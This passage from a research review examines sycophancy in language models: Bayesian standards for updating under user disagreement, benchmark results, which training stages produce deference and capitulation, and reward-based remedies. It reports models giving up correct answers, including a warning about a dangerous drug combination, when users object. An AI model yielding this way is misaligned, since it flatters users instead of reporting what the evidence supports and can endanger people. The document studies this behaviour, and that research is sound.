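Even if the push were constant, researchers would not know where the tendency came from. They would have to repeat the measurement on the base model to see whether the push was there before post-training. They would also need to vary how reliable the user is, because a perfectly rational adviser would show a constant push too.

### How far should the model have moved?

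Bayes' rule gives the change in belief that a piece of evidence warrants. Assume that there are only two answers and that the user picks the right one with probability r, whichever it is. When the user disagrees, the assistant's lead should change as follows:

new lead = old lead − ln(r / (1 − r))

Suppose the assistant gives "dangerous" a probability of 80%, a lead of 1.39. If a pharmacist who is right 90% of the time says the drugs are safe together, that warrants a push of ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20. This lowers the probability of "dangerous" to 31%, so the assistant should change its answer. If a user who is right 60% of the time says the same thing, that warrants a push of only 0.41. The probability of "dangerous" is then 73%, so the assistant should keep its answer.

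The warranted push depends on the user's reliability, not on how sure the assistant was. If the assistant had started at 99% confidence in "dangerous", the pharmacist's opinion would still have lowered that confidence by 2.20 units, but only to 92%. So a model that followed Bayes' rule exactly would also yield more often when unsure, even with no sycophancy.

The same reasoning applies to an objection that gives no reason. If users object to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, an objection triples the odds that the answer is wrong, which warrants a push of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 in log-odds. A more forceful repetition warrants little more, because it comes from the same person with the same knowledge.

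In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) built a test based on this rule. The model first sees several clues of known reliability, which determine how confident it should be in its answer. A source then asserts the opposite and states how often it is right. The model should switch only if that figure exceeds its own confidence.

The released Qwen2.5-7B made the right decision in 64% of these cases. In a related test, it accepted a reliable source's correction 67% of the time and kept its answer 52% of the time when the source was no better than a coin toss. It kept its answer only 16% of the time under social pressure that offered no evidence. The prompt supplied all the relevant information, so a gap in pretraining is unlikely to explain these failures, though poor reasoning about probabilities could explain some of them.

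Kumaran and colleagues measured how much Gemma 3 12B overreacts to advice. When the model could not see its first answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, while agreeing advice raised it only 1.1 times as much. If the model simply trusted advice too much, it should have overreacted to both kinds, but the large error occurred only when the advice contradicted its answer.

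Outside such experiments, nobody tells the model how reliable the user is. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) therefore treats Bayes' rule as a standard for judging a change rather than a description of how models work. On this view, the weight a user's claimed expertise deserves depends on the system's role and the stakes. Guo and colleagues similarly want a medical assistant for physicians to be open to correction and one for patients to hold its ground more firmly.

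### Comparing models with their own beliefs

*BASIL*, by Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, applies Bayes' rule to questions that may have no agreed answer. The researchers asked models to predict how conversations would end, to judge whether actions were moral, and to judge whether behaviour was socially acceptable. For each outcome X and piece of evidence E, a model stated how likely X was, and how likely E would be if X were true and if it were false. These three numbers determine what the model ought to believe after learning E:

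P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) / [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × P(not X)]

For example, a model might give a negotiation a 40% chance of ending in a deal. It might also put the chance that both sides are willing to compromise at 60% if a deal follows and 30% if not. After learning that both sides are willing to compromise, it should raise the probability of a deal to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.18) = 57%.

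The researchers then asked the model for its actual estimate in three prompts, which gave the evidence alone, gave it as Anna's reason for expecting a deal, and replaced Anna with "I". If the estimates were 60%, 65% and 80%, Anna's opinion would have added 0.21 in log-odds, and attributing it to the user would have added a further 0.77, the part that counts as sycophancy.

| Model | Shift from a third party's opinion | Further shift when the opinion is the user's |
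|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

All six models gave the user's opinion extra weight, and each of these further shifts was statistically significant, but their sizes varied greatly. A shift of 1.16 would move an estimate from 50% to 76%, while one of 0.07 would move it to less than 52%. In GPT-4o-mini, most of the movement would have occurred whoever held the opinion. The largest further shift also depended on the method, with Llama 3.2 1B's falling from 1.16 to 0.35 when the researchers sampled five estimates per question.

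Missing knowledge cannot easily explain the difference between "Anna" and "I", because the question and the evidence are the same. The user also has no obvious advantage over Anna in these tasks, since both are onlookers. The comparison would be harder to interpret in the drug example, because users may know things about their own health that a third party does not. The experiment didn't compare base models with released ones, so the extra weight on "I" could have arisen at any stage of training.

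The comparison with Bayes' rule is less convincing. Atwell and colleagues report that user opinions increased the error when a model had already moved its estimate too far, and usually reduced it when the model had not moved far enough. The first finding is arithmetic, because raising an estimate that is already too high has to increase the error. The second is a useful warning that a sycophantic shift can accidentally bring a model that moved too little closer to the right estimate.

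The calculated standard also leaves out the opinion. In the example, it is 57% whether or not anyone expects a deal, even though an informed person's expectation would be evidence. The prompts don't include how reliable the user or the third party is, so the method cannot measure how much of the response to either was warranted. It can only show that a model treated two apparently equal sources differently.

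There are also practical weaknesses. A language model wrote the evidence for two of the three tasks, and human reviewers judged about 92% of the evidence sound for the moral questions but only 77% for the conversations. About one in six of the calculated standards were exactly 0 or 1, which can exaggerate or hide errors. The standard checks only whether a model's beliefs fit together, so a model that starts from a false belief about two drugs and updates it consistently would pass.

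### Corrections and new errors

When the right answer is known, it is simpler to check whether a change was for the better. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on their answers to mathematics and medical questions. They counted changes from a wrong answer to a right one (progressive sycophancy) separately from changes from right to wrong (regressive sycophancy). The models made one of these changes in 58.19% of cases. The change was from wrong to right in 43.52% of all cases and from right to wrong in 14.66%.

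Most of the headline figure therefore comes from models improving their answers. *FIGS* (2026) objects to giving justified corrections and unjustified concessions the same label. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that the combined rate also depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with. Their audit of the benchmark shows how much the two rates can differ. In these tests, the user named a wrong answer if the model had been right and the right answer if the model had been wrong.

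| Model | User's objection | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Names no answer | 18.5% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Names an answer | 43.5% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | Names no answer | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | Names an answer | 1.0% | 42.4% |

Both models followed the user more often when the user named an answer. In Qwen3 4B, the whole increase came from corrections, whereas Qwen2.5 3B also abandoned many more right answers. A combined rate would hide that difference. Yang and colleagues use only the harmful rate when they compare training stages with this benchmark.

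Naming an answer also distorted the benchmark's comparison of deference, where the user's claim comes before the model's answer, with capitulation, where it comes after. Fanous and colleagues had found more deference than capitulation on mathematics, but their two mildest objections named an answer only in the deference condition. Gupta and colleagues added the missing version, which names an answer after the model has replied. In three of five settings, models then yielded 14 to 33 points less often when the claim came first. Both exceptions involved Qwen3 4B, and the audit tested only three small models.

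Separating the two rates does not show why a model changed its answer. Wrong answers often have smaller leads than right ones, so a push of fixed strength will correct more errors than it introduces. If a model leads by 1 on its wrong answers and by 4 on its right ones, a push of 2 overturns every wrong answer and none of the right ones, even if the model never considers what the user said. The large share of corrective changes in SycEval is therefore not evidence that the models could tell good objections from bad ones.

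*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* comes closer to answering this question because it presents the same evidence once as a reference note and once as the user's own claim. A model that corrects itself only when the evidence comes from the user is responding to the user, while one that corrects itself in both cases, and keeps its right answers when asked "Are you sure?", is responding to the evidence.

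## At which stage of training does yielding appear?

Testing a released model can show how much a user can sway its answers, but not when in training it learned to yield. Several groups therefore ran the same tests on successive checkpoints in 2026. They disagree about the origin of yielding, but part of that disagreement disappears once we separate deference from capitulation.

### The old dispute over base models

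Perez and colleagues, Wei and colleagues and nostalgebraist got different results for base models on similar tests. In these tests, a fictional user gives a short biography that includes an opinion, then asks which of two options the model agrees with. A model that ignores the biography should side with the user about half the time. Anthropic's larger pretrained models sided with the user far more often, and Google's PaLM base models with 62 billion parameters or more showed similar agreement, but OpenAI's base models scored at or slightly above 50%.

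Instruction tuning made PaLM agree with users more, and some of OpenAI's later, tuned models also clearly agreed with the user. Using Anthropic's exact prompt wording changed the scores of OpenAI's base models by only a few points. None of the three companies had published its training data, so outsiders could not find out why the models differed.

Newer open models show the same pattern that Perez and Wei found, though less strongly. Yang and colleagues gave the same test to the base versions of SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and all three sided with the user 71–72% of the time. Perez and colleagues pointed out a possible cause other than flattery. Web text contains many conversations between people who already agree, so a model that predicts such text well will often follow an opinion with agreement.

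### Deference is already there in base models

Yao and colleagues made the most careful comparison of training stages. They tested 13 checkpoints of 7 to 8 billion parameters from five lineages: Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3 (which starts from the Llama 3.1 base), Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They gave each one a multiple-choice question alone, then again with a line above it that named an option. The 40 versions of this line varied the speaker, the speaker's reliability and how strongly the speaker stated the claim.

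Post-training increased the models' leads by a factor of two to twenty, depending on the lineage and the questions. In Olmo 2 the lead grew at every stage, while in Tülu 3 it grew through SFT and DPO and then levelled off. The push from "I think the answer is X" varied much less than the lead. Within a checkpoint, it differed by at most a factor of two or three between the weakest and firmest answers, while their leads differed several times over. Because their leads were larger, the released models changed their answers less often than their base models, even though the claim pushed them at least as strongly.

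Yao and colleagues then compared ten pairs of lines, such as one citing a professor and one citing a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and checked whether the same line swayed both the base model and its released descendant more. Across five pairs of models and four sets of questions, the direction matched in 196 of 200 checks. Some of the shared preferences are subtle. A professor who "said" the answer usually carried more weight than one who "insisted" on it, as might also be true for a reader of ordinary prose.

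The 196 matches are weaker evidence than they may seem, because they record only which line pushed harder, the researchers chose the comparisons, and post-training did reorder the middle of the ranking. Much of the push also doesn't depend on the speaker. The line "One of the listed options is B" does not endorse B, yet it produced between half and all of the push of the professor's statement. In base models, the stranger who is nearly always wrong had about the same effect as this bare mention, and the professor or the user added only about one unit of log-odds to it. So part of what looks like deference in a base model is the effect of mentioning a letter.

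Post-training changed how much extra credit some lineages gave the professor and the user. The released Olmo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models gave them two to four units more than a bare mention, while the Llama 3.1 descendants stayed close to their base model. Post-training also taught some models to discount the stranger who is nearly always wrong. No base model did this reliably, but the released Qwen2.5 models of 14 to 72 billion parameters discounted the stranger by about four units.

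"I think the answer is X" moved the Qwen2.5 base models by 1.4 to 2.8 units at every size from 7 to 72 billion parameters. This is some evidence against missing knowledge as the cause, because larger models know more and the effect should therefore have shrunk with size. Larger base models did give relatively more weight to the professor and less to the user.

### Capitulation mostly comes later

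In a second experiment, the model answered first and the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base model of Olmo 2 stopped answering with a letter after this reply, which left three base models to compare. These dropped almost none of their firmest correct answers and at most 20% at any other level of firmness, except that Qwen2.5 dropped more of its weaker ones. The released models dropped more than half of their weakest correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. The difference was less clear on one set of two-option questions, where base models also gave way.

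Both models already yielded after SFT, so preference optimisation can't have started the habit. In Tülu 3 the SFT checkpoint yielded most and DPO reduced the rate, whereas in Olmo 2 the rate rose at every stage, including preference optimisation.

Naming an alternative had a much stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is X", the post-trained models switched answers on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. Olmo 2 changed all of its firmest answers at every stage after pretraining, and the released Mistral and Llama 3.1 changed nearly all of theirs. Qwen2.5 was the exception, changing nearly all of its weakest answers but only about a quarter of its firmest.

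Yao and colleagues call this compliance rather than a response to evidence. A high switching rate at every level of firmness does not quite prove this, because a push larger than the largest lead would produce the same result. But Mistral's typical lead in this format was at least 14 units, or odds of about 1.2 million to one. By Bayes' rule, a user's disagreement could justify overturning that lead only if the user was wrong less than once in a million questions. Nobody has told the model that the user is that reliable, so either the model is far too confident in its original answers or it is switching for some reason other than evidence.

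Llama 3.1's base model does not fit the division into early deference and late capitulation. It switched to a suggested alternative on about half of its correct answers, regardless of its confidence in them. Capitulation to an objection that offers no other answer may come mostly from post-training, but capitulation to a suggested answer can start earlier.

### Three pipelines and three tests

Yang and colleagues followed three open training pipelines from base model to release, using tests that cover more than multiple-choice facts. They used SycEval, scored by the share of right answers that the model gives up, and the opinion test from Perez and colleagues. They also used ELEPHANT, which measures social sycophancy, such as validating a user's feelings, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a doubtful premise, rather than yielding in the strict sense.

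| Test | Model | Base | SFT | After preference optimisation | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
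| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine rows, the SFT checkpoint had already reached at least 92% of its score after preference optimisation. Preference optimisation raised the score in four rows, by an average of 4.2 points, so Yang and colleagues give it a secondary role.

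The 92% figure understates the importance of preference optimisation in some rows. A neutral model scores 50% on the opinion test, so it is fairer to compare each stage's contribution with the total rise from the base model. Tülu 3's score rose by 19.9 points between pretraining and the end of DPO, and DPO contributed 7.2 of those points, more than a third. The largest late rise, 11.7 points in Olmo 3, came during the final reinforcement learning, after preference optimisation.

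The base models' SycEval scores are also hard to interpret. Every rebuttal included a wrong answer, and the stronger ones added a false claim of expertise, an invented argument or a fabricated citation. Half of the rebuttals came before the question, so the score mixes deference with capitulation. When the rebuttal came afterwards, the base model's prompt was a transcript ending with "Revised Answer:". A good text predictor would predict a different answer after that label, even if it had no tendency to defer to people. The high scores therefore don't contradict the finding that base models mostly withstand a bare objection.

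SFT more than doubled the rate at which SmolLM3 lost right answers, from 24.5% at the midtraining checkpoint just before it. The base model's rate was higher still, so comparing the SFT checkpoint only with the base model would suggest that SFT helped.

On ELEPHANT, SFT produced the largest jump in every family, though only 15–48% of the base models' responses were coherent enough to score. The averages exclude two measures that DPO changed in Olmo 3. On posts whose writers other people had judged to be in the wrong, DPO made the model avoid direct guidance more often (66% to 84%) and accept the writer's framing less often (88% to 71%).

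#### Which training data carry the habit?

To look for a source in the training data, Yang and colleagues took 450 of the opinion questions and recorded the model's internal activations when the answer agreed with the user and when it did not. They used the average difference between the two as a direction, then scored samples of the training data by how far each example pushed the model's activations along it.

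Examples from SFT and preference optimisation scored about the same in SmolLM3, while SFT examples scored higher in Tülu 3 and preference examples scored higher in Olmo 3. But SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference optimisation, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family came from SFT.

I would not put much weight on the volume argument, because DPO learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, and the average score of its examples is a poor measure of that difference. In all three families the chosen responses scored higher than the rejected ones, so preference optimisation pushed in the sycophantic direction. The direction may reflect warmth as well as agreement, since the top datasets were full of named characters and words such as "glad" and "pleased". In Olmo 3, artificially strengthening the direction hardly changed the sycophancy of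 the model's open-ended responses (up 0.8 on a 100-point scale, with a standard error of 3.4). Yang and colleagues describe the scores as suggestive rather than causal.

### Do most base models barely yield at all?

The strongest evidence that yielding appears in post-training comes from *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* by Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who are not the team that audited SycEval. They compared five base models with their released versions on seven kinds of misleading cue, including a suggested answer, an irrelevant fact, wrongly labelled examples and a fake earlier reply from the assistant. They counted a flip when a model answered correctly without the cue but chose the cued option with it. The base version of Llama 3.1 flipped 11 times, and the released version flipped 5,953 times.

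Those counts exaggerate the contrast because the base models answered far fewer questions correctly in the first place. A fairer comparison divides the flips by the number of usable pairs, those in which the model either flipped or kept its right answer. Each cell below gives the base model first and the released model second.

| Model | Usable pairs | Flipped, all cues | Flipped, suggested answer only |
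|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,173 / 12,686 | 0.3% / 46.9% | 0.5% / 33.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,987 / 16,458 | 1.6% / 31.7% | 1.8% / 14.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 1,437 / 11,290 | 6.6% / 49.8% | 8.4% / 36.6% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 3,707 / 11,046 | 7.6% / 64.7% | 7.2% / 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10,248 / 15,583 | 54.4% / 23.6% | 25.4% / 13.2% |

The gap remains in four of the five families, so the number of correct answers does not explain it. The base models' low number of correct answers is still a reason for caution, because the prompts were written for assistants and probably kept the base models from answering normally. In the plain format that Yao and colleagues used, Llama 3.1's base model answered 64% of general-knowledge questions correctly, against 67% for the released model, so missing knowledge can't explain why it had only a quarter as many usable pairs as the released model in this experiment.

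A preference for one answer letter could also make a base model appear to resist the cue. If the model ignores the question and favours A, it will be right whenever A is correct, and it will still choose A when the cue points to another answer, which counts as resisting. Gupta and colleagues checked for letter effects in the released models but report no such check for the base models, so this flaw is possible but not established.

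Their analysis of model activations is easier to reconcile with deference appearing early in training. They tested whether a base model's activations distinguish the prompts on which the released model yielded from those on which it didn't. For most cues, the activations barely distinguished the two. For a suggested answer, however, a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.54 when the suggestion was removed from the prompt. Base models apparently represent an explicit suggestion even when they don't act on it.

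Gupta and colleagues also followed Olmo 2 through its training stages. Of all the pairs in which the model knew the answer, it flipped on 5.3% as a base model and 57.7% after SFT. The later stages changed its internal representation of the cues relatively little. As in the capitulation results, the biggest change came before preference optimisation.

In Qwen2.5, by contrast, the base model gives in more often than the released model. Qwen2.5's developers used earlier Qwen assistants to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, and Gupta and colleagues suggest this may be the reason.

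### Signs inside the model

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for sycophancy in Olmo 3 before the model could hold a conversation. They had 17 pretraining checkpoints continue stories about a character who either agreed with everyone or did not, and used the difference in average activations between the two kinds of story as a direction for sycophancy. By 0.22% of the way through pretraining, adding this direction to a checkpoint's own activations made it more sycophantic. Directions from early checkpoints also made the fully post-trained model more sycophantic.

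This shows that the model learned early to represent sycophancy, which doesn't mean it had become sycophantic. The same method found directions for evil and rudeness just as early, and that isn't evidence that pretraining alone makes a model evil. Post-training also weakened the model's response to steering along the sycophantic direction, mainly at DPO, the stage at which Blank and colleagues saw capitulation rise in Olmo 3. A model can evidently become harder to steer into a flattering persona while also becoming quicker to abandon an answer.

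*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) argues that post-training adjusts a mechanism for following cues that pretraining has already built. The evidence comes from attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on. In each of 15 checkpoints, the researchers identified the head that attended most to the cued letter, and models where this head attended more strongly yielded more often (r = 0.96). But when they chose the head in the base model and followed it through later checkpoints, the correlation was −0.47. Post-trained models may therefore use the same kind of mechanism, though it seems to involve different heads.

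### Watching it appear during pretraining

Huang and Cai could see when yielding began because they had 504 checkpoints from pretraining alone. They wrote the model's first answer themselves so that every checkpoint started with the same one. For example, a narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, the assistant's prewritten answer is that this was wrong, and the user says it was acceptable. To isolate the effect of disagreement, they measured how often the model abandoned the verdict after the user disagreed and subtracted how often it did so after a neutral remark.

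The timing differed between lineages. In Olmo 3 7B, the extra share of verdicts lost when an opinion was stated jumped from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 steps of the start of midtraining, when its developers introduced instruction data. Yielding to bare challenges rose about 2,000 steps later. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from its first public checkpoint. In Apertus 8B, the extra share lost stayed low throughout pretraining, was 10 points in the base model, and rose to 27 at SFT. Across 29 lineages, it typically moved 11 points, up or down, between the base and released models.

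The average, however, is a poor guide to which questions are vulnerable. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions each released model would yield on most, after accounting for how it answered without pressure. In the six released models they studied most closely, the base model explained at most 15% of the remaining variation for stated opinions, while the model's own DPO checkpoint explained 85–98%. A base model might yield about as often as the released model built from it, but on different drugs. Pretraining may thus make a model generally prone to yield, with SFT and DPO determining which questions it yields on.

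### Where the studies agree and where they conflict

The experiments differ in ways that could easily change the answer. Deference and capitulation are different behaviours, base models are sensitive to prompt format, and naming an alternative answer is much more effective at making models yield than expressing doubt alone.

| Study | Behaviour | Prompt format | Pressure | Control for firmness | Main result |
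|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Deference | Plain question with one added line | A claim that names an option | Compares answers with equal leads | Present in every base model |
| Yao and colleagues | Capitulation | Chat format, also for base models | Bare objection | Compares answers with equal leads | Rare in base models, common from SFT on |
| Yang and colleagues, SycEval | Both, mixed | Base models see "Revised Answer:" | Named answer, sometimes with invented evidence | None | High in base models, lower after SFT |
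| Yang and colleagues, opinions | Deference | Biography and two options | Stated opinion | None | Moderate in base models, higher after SFT |
| Gupta and colleagues | Mostly deference | Prompts written for assistants | Suggested answers and other cues | None | Rare in four of five base models |
| Blank and colleagues | Capitulation | Multiple choice, then a reply | Mainly bare objections | Correct first answers only | Rises sharply at DPO in Olmo 3 |
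| Huang and Cai | Both, measured separately | Labelled transcript with a planted answer | Stated opinions and bare challenges | Subtracts changes after a neutral remark | Usually present before post-training |

Blank and colleagues found that DPO raised Olmo 3's rate of lost answers by 20 points, while Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points. The table explains this apparent contradiction fairly well. Blank and colleagues saw the larger rise only when the user named no alternative, and in Yang and colleagues' tests the user always named one.

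The findings on DPO are also more consistent than the headline results suggest. Yao et al., Yang et al. and Blank et al. all found that, after DPO, Tülu 3 gave up right answers less often in response to an objection, while an Olmo model did so more often (Olmo 2 in Yao et al., Olmo 3 in the other two). Whether preference optimisation raises capitulation seems to depend on the training recipe, particularly the preference data.

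Two conflicts remain, the first about deference. Yao and colleagues found that base models follow a suggested answer more often than the models trained from them do. Gupta and colleagues found that most base models almost never follow one, although the two studies had four base models in common. The prompt format is the most likely reason, but nobody has compared both formats on the same questions. I find the results from the plain format more convincing because the base models could answer the questions in it.

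The second is about bare objections. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) traced abandoned answers to a small group of attention heads that attend to the user's expressions of doubt. According to Yao and colleagues, the same team found that base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters abandon their answers about half the time after a bare challenge, far more often than the larger ones Yao and colleagues tested. Some of this may be instability rather than yielding, since Olmo 3, at the end of its first pretraining stage, abandoned 46% of its planted verdicts after a remark that applied no pressure. Planting the answer could also explain why Huang and Cai see so much early capitulation, because a model may readily give up a verdict it would never have chosen.

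### How preference training can leak into earlier stages

All of these comparisons assume that preference training has not influenced the base model or the SFT model. This is true of a model's own preference training, but models now learn from one another's output, so another model's preference training can influence them at these earlier stages.

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have posted large numbers of its conversations online, and later pretraining data include some of them. Developers also add such text deliberately, as in Olmo 3's midtraining and Qwen2.5's synthetic data. If RLHF made an early assistant too agreeable, a later base model trained on its conversations will predict that an assistant agrees. A researcher will then find sycophancy in that model before its own preference training, even though the original cause was the preference training of the earlier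 assistant.

This could explain the jump in Olmo 3 at midtraining, and perhaps Qwen2.5's unusual base model. It can't explain every case, because the PaLM and Anthropic models that agreed with users' opinions in the early tests were trained on text collected before ChatGPT existed. So was Pythia, whose answers shifted when Du and colleagues put a false statement before the question. But OpenAI's base models from the same period hardly agreed with users at all, so early text did not produce the same result in every model. The four base models behind the ranking of sources all came after ChatGPT. Repeating that test on an older model would show whether the ranking existed before then.

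The same problem affects SFT more directly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that preference-trained frontier models wrote a sizable part of the SFT data in their three pipelines. If those models concede too easily, SFT teaches the student model to do the same. Even harmless-looking data can have this effect. Blank and colleagues made Olmo 3 capitulate more by fine-tuning it only on responses from a preference-trained teacher.

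In a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues scored a dataset of human preferences along their sycophancy direction. It scored lower than both the SFT data and the preference data in all three families. This would fit with model-written data carrying the habit, but a direction that responds to warm language might also score human forum posts low because they are blunter. For now, "SFT causes capitulation" is only a claim about when the behaviour appears in these models. We don't yet know whether the habit began with people who write gracious concessions or with another company's reward model.

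### A third cause

Even after allowing for these leaks, some deference seems to come from ordinary pretraining. In human text, what someone asserts tends to shape what comes next. If a pharmacologist says two drugs are safe to take together, the rest of the page will probably treat them as safe. A model has to use this pattern to predict the page well, and it can learn to do so without being rewarded for agreement.

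A knowledge gap doesn't explain this deference either. The push was about as large on firm answers as on weak ones, and it did not shrink as base models grew. Enough pharmacology text might hide the deference by increasing the lead of "dangerous" until "I think they're safe" no longer changes the answer. But the same sentence would still reduce that lead by as much as before, and it could still change the answer on another drug that the data covered thinly.

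The original two causes therefore leave out a habit of treating claims in the text as evidence, which a model learns by predicting what people write. Some of that habit is worth keeping, since a pharmacologist's opinion usually is evidence. But base models apply it crudely, giving a stranger who is nearly always wrong about as much weight as a bare mention of the answer. Later training can make a model better at separating reliable sources from unreliable ones, as it did in the larger Qwen2.5 models, or it can increase the weight given to every user.

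## Which remedies suit learned agreement?

A remedy for learned agreement should weaken the effect of the user's message without changing the model's knowledge. A lower flip rate doesn't show that it has done so. In the drug example, the assistant favored the warning by 2.2 in log-odds before the user objected, and the objection reduced that by 2.6. A developer could prevent the flip by cutting the objection's effect to 1, or by raising the initial 2.2 to 4.6 without changing the objection's effect. But after the second change, an equally strong objection would still flip the assistant's answer on any drug where it initially favored the warning by less than 2.6.

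Most researchers who test remedies count changed answers or have another model score the responses, so the evidence about the push is mostly indirect.

### Correcting the reward

Preference optimisation makes agreement more common when the average weight e^(β × reward) is larger for agreeing responses (m₁) than for correcting ones (m₀). Shapira and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would prevent this. Among all models that agree with false claims no more often than the starting model did, they chose the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. They measured closeness by KL divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions and increases as they become more different.

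The solution follows from what optimisation does to the odds. If the starting model agrees with probability p, then afterwards:

odds of agreeing = p / (1 − p) × m₁ / m₀

To restore the original odds, a developer has to shrink the weight of every agreeing response by the factor m₀ / m₁. Because the weight is e^(β × reward), this amounts to subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of each agreeing response:

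penalty = ln(m₁ / m₀) / β

The penalty is zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. No other correction that meets the constraint stays as close to the ordinary model. The KL divergence between two models has two parts. One compares how often they agree with the user, and the other compares the relative probabilities of responses within each group. The constraint concerns only the first part, so changing the relative probabilities within a group would increase the divergence without helping to meet the constraint. For example, the clearest of the responses that warn the user about the two drugs would keep its advantage over the others.

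In the earlier example, where a tenth of the corrections earned an exceptionally high reward, the penalty at β = 0.5 is ln(1.65 / 1.35) / 0.5 = 0.40. This lowers the reward for agreeing from 1 to 0.60. At β = 1, optimisation already favours correction, so the penalty is zero.

In theory, this remedy changes the log-odds and not just the flip rate, because it removes exactly the amount that optimisation would have added in favour of agreeing. It removes nothing else, so if the fine-tuned model already approved the dangerous combination 40% of the time after the user called it safe, the corrected model would too. Base models often show deference already, and capitulation is often present after SFT, so the correction would leave much of the problem in place.

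The penalty would also be hard to apply. Setting a separate one for every prompt would be impractical and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for agreeing with any false claim. This keeps agreement from rising on average, although it could still rise on some prompts and fall on others. The developer must know which claims are false, which is difficult for the rare drug interactions that raters can't judge either. Training also needs a reliable detector of agreement. People often imply their views through tone or framing, and a strongly optimised model may find ways of agreeing that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues proved their result but left the training experiment to others.

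This method doesn't require developers to find the training examples responsible, which Blank and colleagues tried and failed to do for Olmo 3. However, DPO has no separate reward score to subtract from, so a developer using DPO would have to adapt the method.

#### A penalty from inside the reward model

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tested a similar penalty. They trained a one-layer classifier, or probe, to recognise sycophantic responses from the reward model's internal activations, then subtracted its score:

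new reward = reward − λ × sycophancy score

The probe needed only about 400 labelled examples, but when trained on opinion questions alone, it treated all agreement as sycophantic, even agreement that the earth is round. The researchers therefore added film reviews that a user had described correctly or incorrectly, and labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong.

For the main test, the language model OpenChat-3.5 wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and the reward model picked the best. The user said they liked the poem, disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 then judged how often each stated opinion made the comment more positive than it was without one. The difference between the "like" and "dislike" rates measured sycophancy. Under the ordinary reward from UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, this difference grew as the number of comments to choose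 from increased, whereas with the penalty it shrank.

A second reward model, Starling-RM, did not favour sycophancy. Choosing from more comments reduced the difference even without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further. A developer should therefore check whether a reward model favours agreement before correcting for it.

Shapira and colleagues cite this experiment as support for their single penalty, but the two penalties have different aims. Shapira and colleagues' penalty stops once agreement is back at its starting level, while Papadatos and Freedman set λ by hand and could lower agreement further. The poem test measured tone, so it includes no push against a factual answer and gives no flip rate for such answers. One of the probe's four training sets contained comments on other poems, which made the test easier. The researchers only selected among finished responses, so we don't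 know what a model would learn if trained against the probe.

#### Separating pressure from evidence

A single penalty on agreement could teach a model to resist everyone. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by splitting the reward into five parts: resisting pressure, staying faithful to the context, keeping a consistent position, avoiding needless agreement and being factually correct. They trained five models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt.

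Sycophancy fell on all measures, including by up to 17 points on a test in which the user suggests an answer in advance, even though the training did not include this kind of pressure. Removing parts of the reward showed that each part governed a different aspect of behaviour. However, the 17 points are a change in the rate of sycophancy, which could reflect firmer answers as well as a smaller push towards agreement.

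OpenAI also appears to have adopted a targeted reward. A reference note in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) describes a document that covers both the withdrawal of the April 2025 GPT-4o update and a post-training reward aimed at sycophancy. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) found considerably less sycophancy in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o. This is consistent with such a reward having worked, but the two models differ in too many other ways to attribute the improvement to it.

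### Changing the training examples

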